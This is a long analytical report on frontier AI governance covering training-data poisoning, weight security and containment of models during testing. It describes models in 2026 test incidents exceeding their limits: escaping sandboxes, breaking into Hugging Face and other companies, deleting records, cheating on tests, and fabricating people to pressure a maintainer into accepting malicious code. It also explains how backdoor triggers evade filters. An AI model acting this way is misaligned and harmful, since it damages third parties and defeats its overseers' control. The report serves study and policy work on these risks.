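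In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few poisoned documents an attacker needs. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that a model might learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

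The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, used here as a measure of how disordered a model's output is, by more than 50. The successful attacks raised it by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

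Before this experiment, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, larger models become easier targets, because their developers collect text from more places. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens, and would make up about one token in 36 million for the example model, which has 15 trillion. Nobody has shown publicly that 250 documents would be enough for a model of that size, but in the results so far, the number needed does not appear to rise with model size.

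A random inspection would almost certainly miss the poisoned documents. If the example model's training documents average 1,000 tokens, there are 15 billion of them. Inspectors who read a million chosen at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would need to read about 42 million for a 50% chance. An automated filter can check every document, but one that wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents would produce about 150 million false alarms.

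Gibberish is a mild harm, and a routine quality filter might catch these documents. Souly and colleagues also tested a more worrying attack, in which they fine-tuned a small Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so a standard safety test would not have detected the attack. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted behaviour. Later training may therefore undo some poisoning, but a developer that doesn't know the trigger cannot easily check whether it has.

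Filters have also done poorly against subtler poisoning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on 5,140 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and even the most promising one missed the majority. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) found that even filters given a full description of an attack did not reliably stop it.

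A signatory can therefore carry out the check in Appendix 4.4 of the code without achieving much of its purpose, because an honest search for "indications" of tampering could find none in a poisoned dataset. The check would be more likely to catch a careless employee who alters thousands of records than a careful attacker who adds a few hundred.

The code also exempts weaker models from this check, because the check is part of its security commitment, which doesn't cover any model less capable than one that anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little from a model worse than a free one, but it makes less sense for sabotage, which can harm the users of weaker models too.

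### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies

If developers often can't find poisoned data before training, they need to be able to trace it afterwards. Cybersecurity agencies have written the most practical guidance on this. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led work on guidelines for secure AI development, which 19 international partners endorsed. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published on 31 January, adds to them. The standards body ETSI then turned this material into a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A briefing from the British trade association techUK, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, confirms that the standard builds on both earlier documents.

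On the topics in the table, the UK code and the ETSI standard are almost identical.

| Topic | 2023 guidelines | UK government and ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Hold suppliers to the developer's own security standards; scan and isolate imported models, which could contain malicious code | Assess the risks of external components; repeat evaluations on any released model the developer intends to use |
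| Origin of data | Document data sources; compute digital fingerprints of datasets and checkpoints | Record where public training data came from, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it |
| Development environment | Control access to training pipelines during research as well as deployment; separate environments that hold sensitive code or data | Keep dedicated environments for development and tuning, with the minimum necessary access; keep non-public training data only there |

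The UK government and ETSI both state that developers will probably discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". They therefore recommend that developers record at least the source of each item of training data, such as its web address, and when they collected it. If a researcher later reports that someone tampered with a website during a certain week, the developer can check whether it copied the site that week. The record doesn't prevent poisoning, but without it the developer might not be able to tell which of its models were trained on the tampered page.

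Digital fingerprints can help developers detect changes to a stored dataset. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If an employee secretly altered the dataset, its fingerprint would no longer match the original. A fingerprint would not reveal that a page was already poisoned when the developer collected it, because the file would not have changed since then.

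Separate development environments limit how many people can make such changes. In the example project, an engineer who builds the chat website wouldn't need to edit the training data, so the developer shouldn't let them. The UK code also covers organisations that create AI systems for their own use, so it would apply to a model that a company never sells. The EU AI Act leaves that case in doubt. Neither the code nor the ETSI standard is meant for academics whose systems are only for research and will never be deployed.

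All three documents are voluntary in themselves, although the UK code uses "shall" for its requirements and "should" for its recommendations. The ETSI standard has a more formal status. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but this deadline did not oblige developers to comply. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025 and lists no linked directive or regulation. Following the standard therefore doesn't seem to bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would bring under the AI Act.

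The standard could still help a company that signed the EU Code, because Samwald and colleagues recognise that signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these overlap with the Code. It covers records and access well but gives little help with detecting poisoned data, since it requires "checks and sanitisation" without specifying how much of it the checks should catch.

### "Appropriate" measures and the state of the art

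The EU Code lists examples of safety mitigations rather than setting a fixed standard, mainly because the methods change quickly. Its recitals call finding the most effective ones "an evolving challenge". Chen's and O'Brien's results on filtering both appeared in August 2025, so a fixed standard would have been out of date within a month of the code's publication. A rule requiring developers to monitor models' written reasoning would also have become less useful, since AISI now finds that this reasoning reveals less.

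Methods that work in one setting also often fail in another. Filtering training data made it harder to restore the removed knowledge through fine-tuning, but didn't stop models from using that knowledge when it was supplied in documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried a technique from Anthropic's alignment researchers, training on artificially written documents, and reported negative results at scale. A standard that named one successful method could lead companies to use it where it doesn't work.

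The word "appropriate" arguably leaves the choice to the company. The code's glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and lets a company meet that test by following best practice. It defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as working best. If every large developer relied on refusal training and none filtered its data, refusal training alone could count as best practice, and the companies would in effect have set their own standard.

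In the code's first recital, signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. A company could therefore have to adopt a method that none of its competitors use, if research shows that it works better. The exception is narrow because a developer can rarely rule out a risk conclusively.

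This is a good answer, but the recital uses the word "often", and Measure 5.1 itself doesn't mention the state of the art, while the measures on model evaluation, risk modelling and risk estimation all do. A company's lawyer could argue that the drafters knew how to impose the higher standard and chose not to for safety mitigations. The AI Office could reply that the code tells signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

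The argument would probably depend on how the company releases its model. A developer that plans to publish the weights of a model with dangerous biological knowledge, and relies only on refusal training, would have great difficulty showing that its refusals were robust enough. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes strict data filtering before pretraining as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far for published weights. A developer that keeps its weights private has a better case for relying on refusals, monitoring and output filters, provided that nobody steals the weights.

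In either case, the company makes the first decision but must justify it. It must explain in its report to the AI Office how its mitigations meet Measure 5.1. It must also keep track of why it chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer alternative, and give those reasons to the AI Office on request, which would be hard if it had never considered filtering.

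## Protecting model weights from theft

Refusals, monitoring and output filters protect a model only while its developer controls every copy of the weights. The 26-week project described earlier produces its first checkpoint worth stealing within weeks, and the weights keep gaining value until release.

### Why thieves would want the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is the reference work on this problem. It concentrates on the weights because they combine all the computing, data and improvements in training methods that the developer paid for. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of answers. The thief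 would also need to know the model's architecture, the way its parts fit together, but might be able to infer that from the weights.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets because they are so large. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but the example model's 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill a terabyte. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the developer limited outbound traffic to one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, and the security team would have a good chance of noticing.

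These limits work less well once a model has customers. A one-terabyte model is the same amount of data as roughly 250 billion tokens of text. A service that sends out 100 billion tokens a day must set its limit at least that high, which would let a thief take the whole model in two and a half days, or sooner if the thief first compresses it. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful, and others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A model still in training has no customers, so its developer can set a much lower limit.

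### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

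| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication; access logs; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres; compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; approval by more than one person; decoy systems |
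| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on output built into hardware; confidential computing; no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; protection equal to that for top-secret material |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

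The step from SL3 to SL4 is especially large. At SL3, a developer relies mostly on well-written software, but at SL4 it assumes that the attacker knows of unreported flaws in that software, so it builds its most important protections into hardware. One of these is confidential computing, in which a chip protects data while a program is using it, even from the people who run the machine. In mid-2024 RAND judged this feasible in the near term but not yet ready for commercial use. It wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible".

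RAND offers its security levels as a guide, not a compliance standard, and the higher levels are less certain. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Above that, some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim to have reached SL2 is therefore more informative than a claim to have reached SL4. At any level, one gap can make the other protections ineffective. For example, if a researcher leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief can steal that copy instead.

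### What the EU Code requires

Commitment 6 of the EU Code requires "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for models and their physical infrastructure throughout the lifecycle. The obligation lasts until the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it also covers retired models and old checkpoints.

The signatory first writes a Security Goal that states which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the signatory should expect, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The code doesn't list states among the attackers here, but a signatory whose model could help run sophisticated cyberattacks would struggle to argue that no government would want to steal it.

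Appendix 4 lists the controls. If the developer in the example saves one checkpoint a day during its 16 weeks of pretraining, it will have 112 copies of about a terabyte each. Under Appendix 4.2, it must keep a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy, and its systems must raise an alert if somebody copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. It must encrypt the copies in storage and in transit, as appropriate, with the keys on a dedicated security chip. It may decrypt them only for legitimate use, in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. It must also restrict entry to the data centre to staff who need it and regularly inspect the site for intruders and unauthorised devices.

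Appendix 4.3 covers people and programs that use the weights. The signatory must authorise each one explicitly and review the list at least every six months. In a 26-week project, an engineer who moved to another team in week 2 could therefore keep access until the model was almost ready for release. The signatory must also check the software through which staff reach the weights, and limit how many people can bypass its protections. The code doesn't specify a number. Some of RAND's experts wanted a limit in the low tens, while others thought so few would be neither necessary nor practical.

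The signatory must require background checks for employees and contractors who could read or alter unreleased weights. It must also periodically test its staff's integrity, perhaps by having a tester pose as an outsider and offer them money.

Appendix 4.5 requires signatories to provide evidence that these measures work. They must frequently have friendly experts try to break in (red-teaming), offer rewards to outsiders who find flaws, install software that detects suspicious activity, and have a team ready to respond. But they need independent outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company that is confident in its security staff could therefore decide to skip outside review, even though such a review can reveal overconfidence. RAND requires outside reviews from SL2 upwards.

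The code requires signatories to explain to the AI Office how far their protections align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report, but it doesn't set a RAND level. Overall, its controls are closest to SL3. The Security Goal must cover insiders, as SL3 does, and some controls, such as confidential computing and integrity tests, come from SL4. However, the code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", so a company could argue that the technology isn't ready.

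### Substitutes, staging and the exemption for weaker models

A signatory may replace any of the listed controls with another that achieves the same objective. For example, a signatory that rents computers from a cloud provider might keep its encryption keys in the provider's secure hardware. This flexibility is sensible because data centres differ and a fixed list would soon be out of date. The signatory must justify each substitute, but only in the report it sends to the AI Office shortly before release. In the example project, the finished base model could be protected by a weak substitute for about ten weeks before any regulator read about it.

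The company may also introduce its protections in stages as the model becomes more capable. But a checkpoint is worth more to a thief than its current abilities suggest. Someone who stole the example model in week 12 would have three quarters of the pretraining already done, and could complete the rest with suitable data and enough chips. RAND also warns that some of the strongest protections may take years to build, so a developer can't wait to begin work on SL4 until a test in week 16 shows that it is needed.

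The largest exemption covers models "inferior" to at least one that anyone can download. The example model would probably qualify in its first weeks. It would lose the exemption when it overtook the best downloadable model, which could happen between two rounds of tests, so a prudent developer would have the protections running from the start.

Samwald and colleagues don't explain how to compare two models that are each better at different things. If a new model writes worse computer code than the best public one but knows more about viruses, a company could call it inferior overall. That would defeat the purpose of the commitment, which is to keep systemic risk from theft acceptable, so the better reading is that a model counts as inferior only if it is worse in every ability relevant to that risk.

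### The voluntary codes

The Hiroshima Code covers more assets than Appendix 4.2, which concentrates on weights. In the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Action 6 calls for "robust security controls" and suggests securing algorithms, servers and datasets alongside weights. Organisations should assess their cybersecurity risks, keep weights in an appropriately secure environment with limited access, and regularly review their protections. They should also have a programme for detecting insider threats that is consistent with how they protect their most valuable trade secrets. Because this last standard depends on each organisation's own practices, a company that is careless with its trade secrets could be equally careless with its weights and still meet it.

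In the Seoul Commitments, the companies promised to protect proprietary and unreleased weights by investing in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders. Neither document states which attackers a company should be able to stop, so companies at SL1 and SL4 could both claim to have invested in security. The American state laws also let each company choose its own level of security.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

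Companies have set their own levels of protection in their safety frameworks, and Anthropic has published the most detail about its own. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of stronger protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company first applied them in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule it out.

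Anthropic's security measures include more than 100 new controls. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved programs. Anthropic also began to limit how much data could leave the systems that hold weights. It called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that an attacker already inside the systems would find it very hard to copy a whole model unnoticed. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of its staff, within the 5–10% its policy had anticipated.

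The standard aims to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, hacktivists, and states that attack many targets at once with ordinary methods. It doesn't aim to stop about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or states that specifically target Anthropic. This puts it close to RAND's SL3.

Anthropic's standard differs from RAND's SL3 mainly in which insiders it covers. Anthropic covers only "basic" insiders, defined as people without even temporary access to systems that process the weights. An engineer who can request access under the two-person rule counts as a "sophisticated" insider and falls outside the standard, even if their technical skills are ordinary. SL3 covers disgruntled employees without this exception. The two-person rule should still make theft harder for such an engineer, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its protections as a whole would stop them.

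Anthropic narrowed its standard in this way on 14 May 2025, the same month it announced that it had met the standard. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the record of changes in Anthropic's current policy, the biological threat it was worried about required many people to have unguarded access to a model, and a jailbreak that worked on every request was more likely than theft to give them that access. Anthropic also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights anyway.

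This argument seems weak, because a single employee could give many people access by posting the weights online. Anthropic expects to block a new jailbreak within days or weeks, but it could never recall published weights. Anthropic's point about numbers is better, since a company with 20 trusted engineers faces less risk than one with 2,000. Even so, RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved significant effort. The narrower standard also seems hard to reconcile with the EU Code, which requires the Security Goal to include insiders and makes no exception for those with access. Anthropic may have set a stricter goal in the documents it gives the AI Office.

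The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy kept the existing protections but changed the company's plans for stronger ones. GovAI explains that RAND's SL4 became a recommendation for the whole industry. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the industry eventually adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own 2025 standard does not cover these insiders.

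Anthropic's nearer-term plans are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it may revise. In the 19 October version, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of an unpublished list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the company could have such a model for several months before it finishes the security improvements. This may help explain why it gave protecting weights as one reason for postponing its next pretraining run.

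The roadmap also shows that isolation is hard. Anthropic planned to build a small imitation of its research systems under extreme security, including networks with no outside connection. In May it delayed this by four and a half months to work on its general improvements, and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had a working prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had focused mostly on measuring the loss of productivity, and had not built equally strong physical security.

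A second project deals with attackers who alter a model instead of copying it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and replaced goals, describes a way to check that answers come from a particular set of weights. The company now digitally signs all of its internal model traffic, which has so far caught one harmless fault. The archive also lists a study of confidential computing across all of model development as a candidate project in February. RAND's experts considered confidential computing the best next step, but Anthropic chose the other two projects in April.

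### What the other companies promise

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with the frameworks three other companies had in force at the end of 2025. The RAND levels for Anthropic and Microsoft are estimates based on the attackers each company names, while Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels itself.

| Company | Danger that calls for protection | Level of protection | Nearest RAND level |
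|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for novices making chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | SL3, except for insiders with access to weights |
| OpenAI | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI self-improvement | Security controls | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Recommended level | SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Much faster AI research, then its full automation | Recommended levels | SL3, then SL4 |
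| Microsoft | "High" risk in any area it tracks | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | SL3 |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's security levels, but the level it recommends for biological weapons, SL2, is surprisingly low. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Google may well have better security than its framework recommends, because it has defended itself against state hackers for many years, but outsiders can hold it only to what it has written. For full automation of AI research, the framework adds that the whole industry needs to adopt the recommended protection, which is close to Anthropic's position.

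Microsoft promises its strongest protection for models that pose a "Critical" risk, but acknowledges that security practices need further work. It expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on data leaving the network.

OpenAI ties its security controls to its own capability thresholds, so they are hard to convert into a RAND level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis of version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, points out that the company had not yet specified the safeguards required at its "Critical" threshold. This gap became more important in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework.

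A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, follows the EU Code more closely. It has risk tiers for the code's four compulsory risks and a separate chapter on security. Readers who want to know what the company has promised about weights therefore need both documents.

None of the four currently commits to stopping a top-priority operation by a leading state. Their actual security is harder to judge than their promises, because publishing a full description would help attackers. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart gives a personal estimate that most frontier companies are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced may be starting on parts of SL4.

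### Leaks and imitation

The best-known losses of weights were simpler than the attacks that SL4 is meant to stop. RAND cites a language model from Meta that appeared online in 2023 and one from Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. In both cases the developer had shared the model with people outside the company. Protecting weights therefore also depends on the security of partners. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person and protection against insiders.

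For 2025 and 2026, the public record is clearer about attempts to imitate models than about theft of their weights. *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including the illicit distillation of Claude into rival models. One of these cases involved a model from Anthropic's most capable families, Fable and Mythos. Encryption and a register of copies don't prevent distillation, because the imitator never touches the weights. The developer has to notice suspicious patterns in how customers use the model. Before release, an imitator would have to get into the company's internal systems, so limits on staff access matter more.

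In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a confirmed breach of a major AI company. A lack of confirmed weight thefts would not be very reassuring because, according to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anybody discovers them. Several national security experts also told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states.

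AI may also make RAND's 2024 estimates too optimistic. RAND's lower security levels assume that criminal groups rarely have large supplies of unreported software flaws. If criminals can use a model to find such flaws, SL3 may no longer stop them. Defenders can use the same models to repair their software, but they have to find the flaw first and install the repair everywhere. Anthropic seems to share this concern. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that cyberattacks drove more of the changes to that report than anything else, including some to its appendix on weight security, even though they have no chapter of their own.

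### Whether a company can stop a leading state

A leading state can spend far more on one theft than a company would normally spend on preventing it. RAND cites an American defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a remark by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. States also reuse their tools, so attacking one more company costs them little. RAND concludes that a company will probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

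Anthropic argues that SL4 should be a goal for the whole industry because protecting one company's models does little if its rivals' models are easy to steal. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and a state has a 50% chance of stealing each one. The chance that it gets at least one is 87.5%. If one company reduces its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to about 76%. If all three do so, it falls to about 14%.

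This argument depends on the three models being equally good. If one company is six months ahead, a thief can't get an equivalent model elsewhere, so that company's security protects the public whatever its rivals do. The case for waiting for others is therefore weakest for the company with the most dangerous model. Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead also treats a leading company differently from one with close rivals.

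Governments could help companies by sharing secret intelligence about planned attacks and vetting staff more thoroughly than an employer could. Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* proposed that AI companies cooperate with the government as banks and other critical industries do. RAND's evidence suggests that such cooperation would not be enough, because foreign agencies can already penetrate several kinds of American critical infrastructure.

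An international agreement could reduce the threat of theft. Anthropic suggests in its current policy that countries and companies bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. They could then focus their security on those outside the regime. But each member would have to trust the others not to steal, and RAND's evidence on how long intrusions stay hidden suggests that a member could cheat for years undetected.

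A government that helps guard model weights also gains insider access to them. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, and warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. A company that let its own government run its security could keep out other states and still lose control of who used the model.

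## Containing models during training, testing and internal use

Even if a company kept every outsider and dishonest employee away from its weights, the model itself could still be an insider threat. In week 18 of the example project, engineers start giving the new model access to the company's code. It can then run programs and use internal services much as a new employee would, except that many copies of it work at once and it cannot undergo a background check. This threat was largely theoretical until the summer of 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted against real companies and people.

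### The model as an insider

In Appendix 4.4 of the EU Code, Samwald and colleagues include "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models" among the insider threats that signatories must guard against. Sabotage could be hard to spot. For instance, a model that helps prepare training data might add examples that make its successor worse at noticing its mistakes.

The appendix requires signatories to run background checks on people who could access unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, check training data for tampering, and run models in sandboxes. Of these four controls, only sandboxing restrains the model itself. A sandbox is often a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software.

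The sandbox's stated purpose is only to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. The appendix has no control aimed at stopping a model from breaking into someone else's computer while leaving its own weights in place. It also doesn't require anyone to watch what a model does inside the sandbox. Appendix 4.5 comes closer by requiring software that detects suspicious activity and a team that responds to alerts, but these may catch an escape only after it has begun.

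Other parts of the code do cover harm to outsiders. Signatories must assess the risks of loss of control and cyber offence, and may develop and use a model only while they judge the risks acceptable. These measures set a result that companies must reach, but do not specify how to contain a model.

The exemption for models weaker than one that anyone can download also applies to Appendix 4.4. It makes little sense for containment, because a model in training may already be inside the company's network, while an attacker using a downloaded model starts outside it.

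California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of these assessments. Catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but only where the foreseeable harm reaches the law's high threshold of casualties or damage. A minor loss of control doesn't by itself violate the law. New York's framework rules cover the same topic from January 2027.

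The voluntary codes include very little on containing models. The Hiroshima Code calls for testing in secure environments and lists models that copy themselves or train other models among its risks, but it suggests no way to contain such models. In the Seoul Commitments, the companies promised safeguards against insiders only for the protection of their model weights, and the text doesn't suggest that an insider could be a model. Neither document has a separate rule on internal use.

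### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its own models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, when the models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. An internal research model that it never meant to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, also took part. Both models were made less likely to refuse requests and ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking in the commercial product. OpenAI chose this set-up to measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on a sandbox to contain them.

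According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a sandbox failed to contain agents that were trying to cheat on a test. The agents were in separate runs and should have worked alone, but they reached the internet, left messages for each other and divided up the work. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents called the hacking unethical in their reasoning and withdrew, but others carried on.

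The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and credentials, and copied private test data into a public dataset. They also got into accounts on four other services and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover what its models were doing.

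The trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but when the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders who handled it didn't know how significant the earlier activity was. Staff repaired the faults they had found and restarted the hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

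OpenAI has signed the EU Code, and it probably met the letter of the sandbox requirement in Appendix 4.4. It had a sandbox and had tested it, and it has not reported that any model copied its own weights. It is more doubtful that OpenAI complied with Measure 1.2, under which signatories continuously assess risks and adjust their protections throughout a model's life. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but it didn't extend this monitoring to the July tests, even though some staff had seen warning signs in May.

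The company has a possible defence, because the AI Act may not apply to a research model that is only used internally, but that defence would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may overstate the monitors' effectiveness, since the company improved them using what it had learned from the incident.

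Whether OpenAI violated California's SB 53 depends mainly on whether it followed its own framework, as the law requires. The public accounts don't establish that it broke the framework, and the harm was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. It is also unclear whether a test counts as "internal use", which the law doesn't define.

### The cases Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The company found three incidents, in which three different models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

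Anthropic was evaluating the models in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. The models kept their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the commercial versions. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. In four runs it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising in its reasoning that the company's systems were real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,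 but stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but it revised that view in September after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped in the original test, which seemed encouraging, but that may have been luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

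The September assessment also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, and described a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Appendix 4.4 of the EU Code is poorly suited to these cases. It aims to prevent self-exfiltration, but there was little risk of that because the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, and no model tried to copy itself. The appendix gave no protection to the organisations that the models could reach through the open connection.

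Anthropic's broader duty under the code was to keep the risks of cyber offence and loss of control acceptable. The company does not appear to have managed those risks well. It hadn't verified that the environments had no internet access, nobody stopped runs that involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the models took data from other companies. A lawyer could argue that the code concerns systemic risk, and that a few break-ins using basic techniques fall well short of the large, sophisticated attacks it describes.

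### AISI's test with Mythos 5

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI left its internet connection open to make the test realistic. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

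In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

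The exercise partly caused this behaviour, because a faulty task description in some runs led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But the model also took actions that weren't permitted in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models when they simulated the situation, although Mythos 5 was the worst.

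A model targeted real people, but no one clearly broke a rule. The codes placed no duty on AISI, a government body that doesn't develop these models. Anthropic and OpenAI did have duties, but the test was close to what the EU Code encourages. Signatories should give outside evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. They must also choose evaluators with appropriate information security, and AISI would probably have passed any reasonable check.

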